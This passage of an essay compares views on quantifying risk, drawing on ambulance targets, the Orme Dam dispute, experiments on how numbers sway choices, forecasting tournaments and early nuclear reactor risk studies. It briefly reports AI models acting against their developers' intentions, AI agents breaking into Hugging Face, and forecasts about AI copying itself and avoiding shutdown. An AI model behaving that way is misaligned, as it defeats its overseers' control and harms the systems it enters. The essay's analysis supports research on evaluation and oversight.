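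Inspectors also used the numbers to detect the cheating. They found a spike that they could not have seen without a time for each call. Publishing only the share of calls under eight minutes would have hidden it, so this case is partly an argument for more detailed data.

The evidence for rigidity is better. England kept its eight-minute ambulance target for about two decades. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes services sending several vehicles to the same call to be sure that one arrived in time, and one in four vehicles was stood down before arriving. Patients with less urgent needs, who had no target, sometimes waited several hours. The government had known about problems with the target since at least 2003 but did not replace it until 2017.

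### False precision in AI risk

AI risk estimates can also look much more exact than they are. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can compress uncertainty and suggest false precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of danger or allocate money.

The invented cyberattack estimate of $32.4 million a year, the product of four factors, shows how this happens. Suppose each factor could be three times too high or too low. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the estimate would be off by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 times. Independent errors partly cancel, because on a logarithmic scale the combined range grows with the square root of the number of factors. The square root of four is two, so the range is 3 × 3, or ninefold, in each direction, from roughly $3.6 million to $292 million. Someone who sees only "$32.4 million" would not guess that the range is so wide.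 Murray and colleagues publish a spread of possible losses for this reason, but a spread is hard to fit into a headline or a threshold, so people will probably repeat the single figure.

Ziosi and colleagues also worry about "premature closure around simplified risk scores". A danger such as losing control of an AI system may arise through many interacting routes, with no clear main one. A team that models and scores one route may stop looking for the others. Developers tend to set thresholds for a similar short list of dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, which gives some reason for concern. According to the OECD, experts at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris warned about groupthink over which risks to include.

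Companies will eventually have to judge a model's total risk, which raises the problem of commensuration again. Established industries sometimes add up weighted scores for separate risks. They also have a rule called "globally at least equivalent", which lets a company accept one risk if it has reduced another by at least as much. Suppose a developer rates four dangers from 0 to 10 and weights them equally. A model that scores 9 for discrimination and 1 for each of the others has the same average, 3, as a model that scores 3 for all four. The developer could even offset worse discrimination with better protection against hackers. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers' frameworks rarely explain how to combine risks, and that nobody has settled whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

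Participants in the Paris discussions also said that any risk limit reflects a value judgment about how safe is safe enough, and that people may overlook this when the limit is a probability. A limit of one expected death a year, for example, treats a yearly accident that kills one person as equal to a disaster that kills a thousand people once in a thousand years. It also does not account for whether the people at risk agreed to the risk or get anything in return. Not all the participants thought AI was too new for such limits, and some pointed out that the nuclear industry was also new when it began discussing them.

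Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, thinks problems arise when governments separate a scientific stage, in which experts measure the risk, from a political stage, in which officials decide what to do about it, because an objection can be excluded before the political stage begins. His example is a trade dispute over the European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. In 1997 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against the ban, partly because it regarded risk assessment as a scientific exercise that excluded social value judgements. European consumers' objections to the beef therefore did not count at that stage unless they rested on a measured danger to health. The WTO's appeal body later rejected the strict separation of the two stages, but the European side still lost the case.

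Budish expects AI policy to drift towards the same "false certainty", because programmers need rules they can turn into code, and judges and regulators like clear lines. Concepts such as fairness are hard to reduce to either. He would rather governments describe risks in words and argue about them with the people affected, and he accepts that the results would be less predictable.

### Putting a score on rights

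The European Union's AI Act is a difficult case for quantification because it regulates systems according to risk, including the risk of harm to fundamental rights. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept under the EU AI Act* points out that the method of measuring risk can therefore determine a system's legal category and the rules that apply to it. Companies that do the measuring may engage in "risk hacking" by choosing a method that puts their product in a lightly regulated category.

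Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply for jobs through an AI screening tool, and 100 of them are disabled. The tool wrongly rejects 20% of the disabled applicants and 2% of the others. That makes 20 plus 198 wrongful rejections, or 2.18% of all applicants. If the tool wrongly rejected only 2% of disabled applicants too, the overall rate would be 2%. A company that reports only the overall rate can therefore make a tenfold disadvantage look negligible, even though the figure is accurate.

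Separate error rates for each group do show the discrimination, as a defender of numbers would reply, but they don't settle how severe the harm is. Somebody still has to decide how many wrongful rejections are as bad as one unlawful arrest. Many people also think that a right protects each person even when violating it would benefit everyone else. If so, it is a mistake to add up violations and compare the total with the benefits.

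### Whether unquantified judgement is easier to challenge

The main objection to this view is that relying on words and judgement instead of numbers may be worse. Anthropic's rating of "very low" is harder to check than a probability would be, just as the judgement of the Victorian actuaries Porter describes was harder to check than standard accounts. Verbal ratings also form a scale, though a vaguer one, and people can stop thinking after reading "low" as easily as after reading "0.3%".

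Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. Bevan and Hood report that a statistical check on deaths in general practices, later tested on the historical records, would have identified him in 1988, but nobody was running such a check at the time. They argue that if Shipman had known about one, he would have killed few enough patients to avoid setting it off, and that many innocent doctors would have come under suspicion of murder. The concern about innocent doctors is a good one, but the argument about Shipman is weaker than they suggest, because evading the check would presumably have meant killing fewer people.

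Bevan and Hood have a stronger example in the children's heart surgery unit in Bristol, where very high death rates in the 1990s became a national scandal. The unit had not tried to conceal its figures, and its staff were distressed by what was happening. An inspector who visited and talked to them might have learned what a statistical check could have missed. Bevan and Hood say that neither Bristol's failures nor Shipman's crimes would have lowered the star rating of the institution concerned.

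Critics of numbers can therefore answer that they want written reasons, recorded disagreement, inspections and a hearing for the people affected, not trust in experts who don't explain themselves. Court judgments seldom contain probabilities, yet the losing side can still challenge them in detail on appeal, so numbers aren't the only claims open to challenge. But a court has to hear both sides and give reasons, and a higher court can usually overrule it. Most AI companies face no similar requirements or review when they assess their own models, and without these a careful written argument is easier to slant than a published count of successes and trials. The critics' answer is a much stronger argument for adding other kinds of scrutiny than for removing the numbers.

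Bevan and Hood take roughly that position. They would keep targets, audit the data properly and send in inspectors at random. The government would also wait until afterwards to reveal exactly how and when managers were measured, since a complete specification in advance "almost invites" gaming. Drivers, similarly, may know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are on or what speed triggers them.

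An evaluator who keeps test questions secret until a developer has decided whether to release a model makes it harder to train the model for the test. But this secrecy conflicts with the demand that AI companies publish their tests and passing rules in advance so that critics can check them. Outsiders can examine the questions later and may find they were poor, but by then the model will be on sale.

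## The view that the effect depends on who can rework the numbers

People who hold a third view think the power to challenge or change a number matters more than whether anybody used one. The railroads had enough power to make the Army engineers explain an interest rate at a congressional hearing. Law school deans understood the U.S. News formula well enough to game it, but for decades they could do little to change it.

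### Measurements and conventions

Alain Desrosières, a statistician at France's national statistics institute who also studied the history of statistics, described what people can rework in a number. Diaz-Bone and Didier (2016), in *The Sociology of Quantification*, translate his formula as "To quantify is to invent a convention and then to measure." A convention is an agreement about what to count and how, such as whether a person who worked for one hour last week counts as unemployed.

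Critics can therefore dispute either the measurement or the convention. In the hypothetical network test, a critic could dispute the measurement by saying that 14 successes out of 20 can't rule out a true rate of 80%. Saying that 80% was always too lenient, or that success with a few human hints should count too, would dispute the convention. Publishing the trial results helps a lot in disputes over the measurement but hardly at all in disputes over the convention. Similarly, critics of a hiring algorithm may accept every published error rate and still reject the company's definition of fairness, since an algorithm usually can't satisfy every reasonable definition at once.

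*Statistics and Social Critique* (Desrosières, 2014) gives the French price index as an example. Unions used the index to argue for higher wages, so the choice of goods in it could affect people's pay. Around 1990, when a law against smoking was going to make cigarettes much more expensive, there was a proposal to drop tobacco from the index. Suppose tobacco makes up 2% of spending and its price rises by 50% while other prices stay the same. Inflation is then 1% with tobacco and zero without it, and both figures are correct. After protests, the statisticians published both indexes and left managers and unions to work out which to use.

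Few challengers get that far. In 2002 a group of activists launched an index of inequality and poverty that combined 58 statistical series. In 2007 another group, made up of French researchers and activists, gave up on finding the "real" unemployment figure and counted everyone who was out of work or inadequately employed. Both projects started useful discussions, but they relied on volunteers and faded when no institution took them over. By contrast, figures on the richest 1% from Thomas Piketty and other economists spread quickly and led to the Occupy Wall Street slogan "We are the 99%". Desrosières concludes that people who propose a rival figure need strong allies as well as a sound argument.

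### How the Yavapai stopped the Orme Dam

The Yavapai rejected the whole idea of putting their land on a scale, which was a more basic objection than disputing a figure or the choice of a basket of goods. Wendy Espeland followed the dispute from the inside while working for a year as a social analyst on the Bureau of Reclamation's study of the dam.

According to *Legally Mediated Identity* (Espeland, 1994), the Bureau's reports never mentioned the Yavapai during the first 30 years that it promoted the dam. The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, eventually forced the Bureau to consider them. The act required federal agencies to compare a range of alternatives to a major project, including doing nothing, and to predict the effects of each. They had to publish the analysis and respond to comments, and opponents could sue. But an agency didn't have to choose the least harmful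 alternative.

The Bureau was slow to comply properly. Its first environmental statement on the wider water project, in 1972, still left out the Yavapai. In 1976 its consultants argued that Yavapai culture had survived earlier forced moves, so it must have strong "survival elements" and would probably survive this one too. This argument helped the opposition organise, and the Bureau later withdrew the document. In 1978 it started again with the largest study in its history, run by planners, sociologists and biologists it had hired because of the act.

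Espeland's 1998 book on the dispute, *The Struggle for Water*, contrasts these younger employees, who believed in "rational choice" methods, with the older engineers, who were committed to the dam. The newcomers expressed economic effects in dollars and scored public preferences by the trade-offs people would make. They also rated and weighted the social effects of each plan to get a total.

Suppose that in such a comparison the dam scores 9 out of 10 for water supply and 1 for its effect on local communities, while an alternative scores 7 and 8. If water gets 80% of the weight, the dam wins by 7.4 to 7.2. If water gets 70%, the alternative wins by 7.3 to 6.6. An opponent who can see the weights can ask who chose 80% and point out that the dam wins only if water gets more than about 78%.

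But the Yavapai weren't asking for a different weight, because no payment or other land could replace the place where their ancestors had lived and died. A teenager on the reservation compared selling it to selling your mother. The philosopher Joseph Raz observed that refusing to put a price on some relationships is part of having them, and that someone who would sell a friend for the right sum doesn't really have a friend. Espeland thinks the land was like this for the Yavapai. Some officials and politicians thought their refusal to name a price was a bargaining tactic.

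The method also had no good way to account for the past, because it compared what would happen under each plan, and what the government had already done to the Yavapai was the same under all of them. In 1875 soldiers had marched about 1,400 people, most of them Yavapai, some 200 miles through winter mountains to another reservation, and many died. Theodore Roosevelt later promised the Yavapai that nobody would force them off their land again, and one man asked Espeland, "Where in all these studies do they say 'You shouldn't break a promise?'"

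Most residents cooperated with the study because they thought a boycott was too risky, but they didn't rely on the study. In September 1981 nearly 100 of them, about a quarter of the reservation's residents, walked 32 miles to the state capitol in temperatures of up to 110°F. They presented the walk as a re-enactment of an 1875 march, and it got wide and sympathetic coverage. Later that year Interior Secretary James Watt decided against Orme. The government would raise one existing dam, replace another and build a new one elsewhere.

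Espeland says that the government would surely have built Orme if the act hadn't forced the Bureau to prepare alternatives. That is plausible, but nobody can check what would have happened without the act or the march. The Yavapai never got the scale changed, and the Bureau still put a market price on their land in its final analysis. They benefited instead from the legal duty to compare the dam with alternatives and from a political campaign that ignored the scale.

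### Seeing a system without being able to change it

The Bureau's critics could go to court, but many people who study an algorithm or a risk report have only the document. The technology and society scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). They argue that disclosure often fails because it relies on shame, which doesn't work on organisations that can tolerate exposure. Companies that trade in personal data have so far resisted calls for openness, partly because the source of a given piece of information is so hard to trace.

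An organisation can also release so much material that nobody finds the important part. Even complete disclosure of an algorithm's code and training data shows only how it worked at one moment, and engineers with full access sometimes can't explain why their system made a mistake. Ananny and Crawford would also examine the people and institutions around the code, including who has the power to change the system. Much of this is theory and selected examples, so it explains how disclosure can fail but not how often.

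*Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) describes the 2050 Calculator, a model of energy use and emissions that the British government made completely open so that anyone could examine it. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people were less inclined to dispute the results because the model was open. This is the developers' impression and not a measured effect, but it's plausible, since people may assume that somebody else has checked the model.

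Expert reviewers can overlook assumptions they share with the people whose model they are reviewing. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British government pension model, and was well qualified because it used the same kind of model. Kemper and Kolkman think this also made it unlikely to ask whether that kind of model was the right one. In Desrosières's terms, such reviewers may be poor at questioning the convention even if they are excellent at checking the measurement.

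### Cotra's case for publishing evidence

Ajeya Cotra of the evaluator METR applies a similar argument to AI companies in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), written after a series of incidents in which AI models acted against their developers' intentions. Cotra thinks the discussion about whether outside groups could verify companies' safety claims is premature, because the claims are too vague to verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

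Collman and colleagues asked companies to publish their odds of catastrophe. Cotra asks for much more of the underlying evidence, from the companies and from outside investigators. She wants investigators to work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, testing them, and publishing as much of what they find as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but could disagree with their judgement.

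One of her three reasons is that competitors could learn from each other. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately, and attempts to set up an exchange for this have struggled. Safety researchers therefore read other companies' system cards and risk reports, but these rarely include enough detail for them to copy a method and test it on their own models.

Cotra also wants to bring in scientists from outside the industry, who currently know too little to contribute much to safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have less to gain than company staff from moving quickly. She expects standards written with their help to balance safety and speed very differently.

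Her third reason is that readers could judge the evaluators. If an investigator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a lenient one. If the evidence and methods were public, a company would find it harder to hire a lenient evaluator without being noticed. Readers could judge METR too, whose reviews of Anthropic's risk reports help shape opinion.

Cotra concedes that complete openness isn't possible, because evaluators have limited time and companies will want to remove trade secrets. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can. She may be right about interpreting the published evidence, but readers can't check whether a differently worded prompt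 would have turned up different evidence.

In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen builds on an argument by Onora O'Neill to claim that experts who must justify themselves to the public may hide their real reasons and invent others that the public will accept. An AI safety researcher might distrust a model because of a pattern that only a specialist would recognise, but cite a benchmark score because it is easier to defend. Cotra's proposal carries less of this risk than a demand for published reasons would, because other specialists could examine the evidence and notice the pattern themselves. But investigators might still avoid collecting evidence that would be awkward to publish.

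Even if all of this worked, outsiders could see the basis of a claim and partly rework it, but they still couldn't make a company reply or change its plans. Cotra presents open evidence as groundwork for shared standards, which she thinks someone will eventually have to enforce across the industry.

### Is this more than "it depends"?

The conditional view can easily become impossible to refute, because its supporters can explain any critic's success by saying the critic had enough power and any failure by naming a power the critic lacked. Desrosières comes close to doing this, since he judged the strength of each figure's allies when he already knew which figures had caught on. The definition of a contestable claim can create the same problem. If a claim counts as contestable only when outsiders can affect the decision, it is trivial to say that outsiders can affect decisions when claims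 are contestable.

To test the view fairly, someone would have to record the conditions before knowing how a dispute ends. They would need to note whether outsiders have the data and the rule for reaching a verdict, and whether any of them has the skill and money to use both. They would also need to note whether the organisation must reply and whether anyone can overrule it.

If this view is right, publishing a bare score should change few decisions, and adding the data should help only where somebody is equipped to use it. The view would be wrong if companies often delayed releases because a critic with no money or allies had objected to a single published score. Two companies that publish the same figures should also revise their decisions at different rates if only one of them has to answer objections. If the rates were the same, the duty to reply would not matter much.

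The view also predicts that people who can rework a number will notice what it leaves out sooner than people who see only the result. If experts with full access neglected unmeasured harms just as much, that would support the critics who think numbers themselves narrow attention.

The cases so far give the view mixed support. The 2050 Calculator fits it if a lack of interested readers counts as one of the conditions. The Orme Dam case fits less well, because the people with the most at stake won without being able to rework the scale. It is better evidence for the importance of legal duties and political allies than for the importance of access to the calculation.

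### Where the three views disagree

All three views accept that numbers can lead people to neglect whatever wasn't measured, but they differ on how far this can be fixed. Critics of numbers expect it wherever jobs or money depend on a score, as with the cancelled eye appointments in England. People who want more numbers reply that a written list of what went into a calculation makes the gaps easier to spot. On the conditional view, the people harmed by a gap must also be able to get it filled, which took the Yavapai more than 30 years and an act of Congress.

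The three camps also disagree about how much influence outsiders gain when a company publishes its risk estimates. Collman and colleagues think a company that had to state its odds of catastrophe would face criticism it now avoids. Critics of numbers expect everyone to argue about the arithmetic without changing the decision. Supporters of the conditional view expect publication to have little effect unless someone can check the figures and the company has to respond.

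Another disagreement is whether a company will keep to a threshold when doing so conflicts with its interests, for example by delaying a major product. A written limit at least makes a retreat visible, and GovAI could compare Anthropic's February policy with the company's original promise to pause. But the written promise did not prevent the retreat. Critics of numbers would also watch for a company that keeps its threshold but quietly makes the test easier to pass. On the conditional view, thresholds will hold mainly where someone other than the company can enforce them.

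Legal force may therefore change the effect, though not always for the better. People who favour numbers hope the law will create the missing duty to reply. Their critics point out that it can lock in a poor measure for years and give companies a reason to choose whichever method puts them in a lenient category. On the conditional view, the effect depends on what the law requires. The National Environmental Policy Act set no numerical limit on harm, but it made the Bureau compare alternatives and respond to objections. A law that sets a threshold and lets the company do the measuring in private would give outsiders much less to examine and challenge.

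## Experiments on numbers, attention and disagreement

The effect of numbers is hard to isolate in the cases of the ambulance targets and the Orme Dam because so much else was happening at the time. In an experiment, researchers can give all participants the same information and vary only whether it appears as a number.

In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) report 21 such experiments with more than 23,000 people. In one, 1,000 online participants chose between Hotel Luxe, which had five stars and cost $400 a night, and Hotel Milton, which had three stars and cost $100. Half saw the prices as figures and the ratings as rows of star symbols, while the other half saw the ratings as figures and the prices as rows of cash symbols. Everyone knew the lowest and highest possible price and rating, so they could convert the symbols into figures. Luxe was the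 choice of 51.6% of those who saw the ratings as figures, compared with 33.0% of those who saw the prices as figures.

Chang and colleagues call this "quantification fixation", a tendency to favour whichever option does better on the attribute that has a number. They found it in many other choices:

| Choice | People | Format of the attribute without a number | Chose the option when its strong point had the number | Chose it when its weak point had the number |
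|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 1,000 | Symbols | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Summer intern | 1,000 | Letter grades | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site | 1,000 | Words | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Worker to hire, for a real bonus | 1,000 | Bar graphs | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity, real donation, in person | 701 | Bar graphs | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Charity, real donation, national US sample | 602 | Bar graphs | 56.0% | 25.9% |

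The gaps range from 12 to 30 percentage points, or about 0.25 to 0.62 on Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two percentages. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A version on Facebook and Instagram attracted only 236 of the 1,000 people the researchers wanted. It showed a similar gap, 48.3% against 35.6%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

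These comparisons don't show what people would have chosen if both attributes had come in the same format. Another experiment tested this by having 2,000 people choose which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance and the other to stay at the company. The engineer more likely to advance was chosen by 32.7% of people when both likelihoods were in words and 27.9% when both were in figures, which is not a significant difference. But the share rose to 44.2% when only the likelihood of advancement was in figures, and fell to 21.8% when only the likelihood of staying was.

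The distortion therefore came from mixing formats. A system card mixes them when it gives a score for hacking and a paragraph on manipulation. Critics of numbers could cite this experiment as a reason to remove the hacking score, and people who want more numbers could cite it equally well as a reason to add a score for manipulation, though something like the Yavapai's attachment to their land can't be given a number.

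### Why the number gets more weight

Chang and colleagues think numbers get more weight mainly because they are easier to compare. Judging the distance between "excellent" and "moderate" takes more thought than seeing that 5 is two more than 3. To test this, they asked 2,000 people to choose between two park projects, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. Some participants saw round scores, such as 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same scores written as 51/68 and 23/92.

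With round scores, 84.1% chose the more beneficial project when benefit was shown as a number, compared with 75.0% when efficiency was. With awkward scores, the figures were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the advantage of having a number reversed slightly, possibly because the other attribute was shown as a bar graph, which is easier to read than 23/92.

In the national charity experiment, people who said they were comfortable with numbers showed more of the bias, but actual skill with numbers made no detectable difference. The experiment did not look at engineers or risk analysts separately, but it gives no reason to expect them to be free of the bias.

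The researchers also tested other explanations. People did not seem to treat a number as a sign that an attribute mattered more, and the bias persisted when the number was a range instead of a single figure. It also persisted in the conference experiment, where participants could convert the words exactly using a key showing that "excellent" meant 5 and "moderate" meant 3. Publishing a conversion rule helps a critic rework a rating, but it may not stop readers from giving the numbers extra weight.

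Regulators often judge one AI model at a time. The bias also appeared in this kind of judgement, when participants saw a single hotel and decided whether to book it. It could also cost participants money. In the hiring experiment, the maths score better predicted how much a worker would earn for the participant, and people who saw the other score as a number earned 6% less.

These experiments are good evidence that a number can draw attention away from things described in words, but the setting was very different from a safety dispute. Most participants were members of the public who spent two or three minutes on a survey, often for 32 cents. They did not argue with anyone, ask where a figure came from or have to defend their choice. The experiments therefore can't show whether a method or a decision becomes harder to reopen once it has a number. Chang and colleagues also suggest that the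 bias might vanish or reverse in moral choices, where people may find numbers distasteful, but they didn't test this.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

An organisation could state how uncertain a number is to warn readers not to rely on it too heavily. Many experts are reluctant to do this because they expect to lose the public's trust.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested that fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third said instead that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher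 or lower".

Across the four experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 standard deviations, while the verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced the number, but the verbal warning lowered that trust by 0.21. The verbal warning's larger effect seems reasonable, since readers learn from it only that the number could be wrong, not by how much.

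The researchers then tested this on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of a real article on unemployment. Readers who saw a rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% considered it less certain than readers who saw the rate alone, but trusted it just as much. Another experiment used migration figures, which are more politically contentious. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less, but reacted to the range in much the same way as everyone else.

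In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Earlier results were more mixed. In one set of studies described in the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of people took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

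An AI company that published the interval of 48.1% to 85.5% around its 14 successes out of 20 would therefore probably lose little trust. But these experiments mostly used official statistics with fairly narrow ranges. Readers may react differently to a company estimating the danger of its own product, especially if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of nine.

Readers also may not take in how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, participants' sense of how uncertain it was did not change significantly. They may not have been able to tell whether a range of 142,000 people was wide or narrow. This weakens the expectation that publishing an interval will prompt challenges, because readers who trust a very uncertain number almost as much as a precise one have little reason to question it.

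### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

Collman and colleagues want AI companies to state their estimates of the odds of catastrophe so that critics can dispute them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when people who disagreed about those odds wrote down their estimates and argued. The project came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys.

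The researchers recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction, and two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. All 22 estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

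For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, debated on a forum and held video calls with members of the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

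Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's main arguments well. The numbers helped to locate the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They also gave similar odds, 30% and 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm in the next thousand years. But they disagreed widely about timing. The median concerned participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450.

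People can also disagree about the odds and still agree on what to do. The sceptics gave a median 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the concerned group gave a median of 32%. One sceptic thought 1% and 25% chances of so many deaths were both "too damn high", and so should prompt the same policies.

### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, events that would shift their estimates and that they could check by 2030. They and the researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if it happened.

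Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person, Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. These figures are consistent because they average out to her present estimate:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

If they averaged 25%, she should already believe 25%. By the same rule, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of finding evidence that would raise that estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

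The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find, by 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%. The groups disagreed sharply about whether the government would require testing before release, with medians of 80% for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics, but knowing the answer would not have changed either group's median estimate of the risk.

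People can interpret the same yes-or-no question differently. Rosenberg and colleagues note that someone who already fears AI may hear "an AI resists being shut down" and picture a powerful government failing to stop it, while a sceptic may expect something harmless that meets the definition on a technicality. The two would then draw different conclusions from the same result. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find more informative questions by having experts build small networks of linked forecasts. The 2023 project considered cruxes that those experts had proposed.

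This project doesn't show that probabilities make people stubborn, because everyone in it used them and there was no comparison group arguing in words alone. It also had only 22 participants, whom the researchers had chosen for their disagreement, and none of them had to decide whether to release or license a model. Scholars who take part in similar collaborations in other fields don't always change their minds either. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

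### Forecasts that people can check

The institute had seen the same deadlock in a larger tournament in 2022. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that specialists and superforecasters debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. That pattern would also appear if those people sincerely expected most of the danger to come later.

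*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, so checking the short-range forecasts hasn't settled which group to believe.

The institute now runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which a single probability doesn't show. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, makes a related objection to single probabilities, using the example of a die. Suppose you know that one side has a star and two are blank, but you haven't seen the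 other three. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, and giving one figure would conceal how little you know. CSET thinks AI risk is mostly like this, and would report both ends of the range.

Some of the panel's forecasts are much easier to check than the odds of catastrophe. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Repeating a question can also show whether panel members change their minds, years before anyone can check the answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the 2026 round was the first to repeat an earlier question, about AI's effect on society by 2040.

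The panel also provides a small example of a successful challenge. One question asked what percentage of panellists would eventually describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The institute mistakenly reported the answers as the probability of each outcome. Someone who was certain that 30% of the panel would say "rapid", and that those panellists would be wrong, would give the same answer as someone who saw a 30% chance of rapid progress. A reader noticed the mistake and objected on a public forum. The institute then corrected both its report and its announcement, according to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The reader could not legally compel a reply, but the institute had published the exact question, which let the reader spot the mistake, and it had little to lose by admitting the error.

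## What happened when nuclear reactor risk was quantified

In October 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first full estimate of the risk from American nuclear power plants. The Commission had a lot to lose by admitting an error, and it took more than three years to disown the overall figure. People have used probabilities to argue about reactor safety ever since.

### Why the regulator wanted a probability

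Early reactor designers listed the accidents they considered credible, such as a burst pipe, and added equipment to cope with each one, without calculating the chance of a disaster. In 1957 a government laboratory estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, replied that such an accident was extremely unlikely, but its only evidence was a poll of experts. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the regulator, reports that some experts refused to estimate the probability because giving a figure would suggest that somebody could know it.

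Early calculations of reactor risk were little help. One method used in the 1960s produced estimates of the chance of a major accident ranging from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion per year of operation. General Electric later estimated the chance of a failed emergency shutdown at less than one in 400 trillion, while the commission's staff estimated it at about one in 1,000.

In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to improve on the 1957 estimate. Wellock (2021), the regulator's historian, says in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the agency's leaders hoped to bury that estimate and reassure the public. Saul Levine, who managed the project day to day, wanted a tool that regulators could use. Commissioner James Ramey feared what the team would find and said he would oppose the study if it showed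 the loss of even one life. He also added a section comparing nuclear power with everyday risks, which later caused much of the trouble.

### How the study worked

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram.

An event tree maps what could happen after one failure. Suppose a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses cooling water. The analyst asks whether the plant has electric power, whether the emergency cooling works, whether other equipment removes radioactivity from the air, and whether the containment building holds. Four yes-or-no questions give 16 paths, but many make no sense because, for example, none of the other systems can work without electricity. The analyst removes those paths and multiplies the probabilities along each remaining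 one. If a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that path leads to a melted core once in a million years.

Analysts use a fault tree to estimate the probability that a system such as the emergency cooling will fail. They start with the failure and work backwards to its causes. In the team's example, safety equipment loses power if either its alternating current or its direct current fails, so the analyst adds the two probabilities (0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002). The alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's own generators both fail, so the analyst multiplies those probabilities. The tree continues down to valves, pumps and human mistakes, for which the team could find at least some records, often from other industries.

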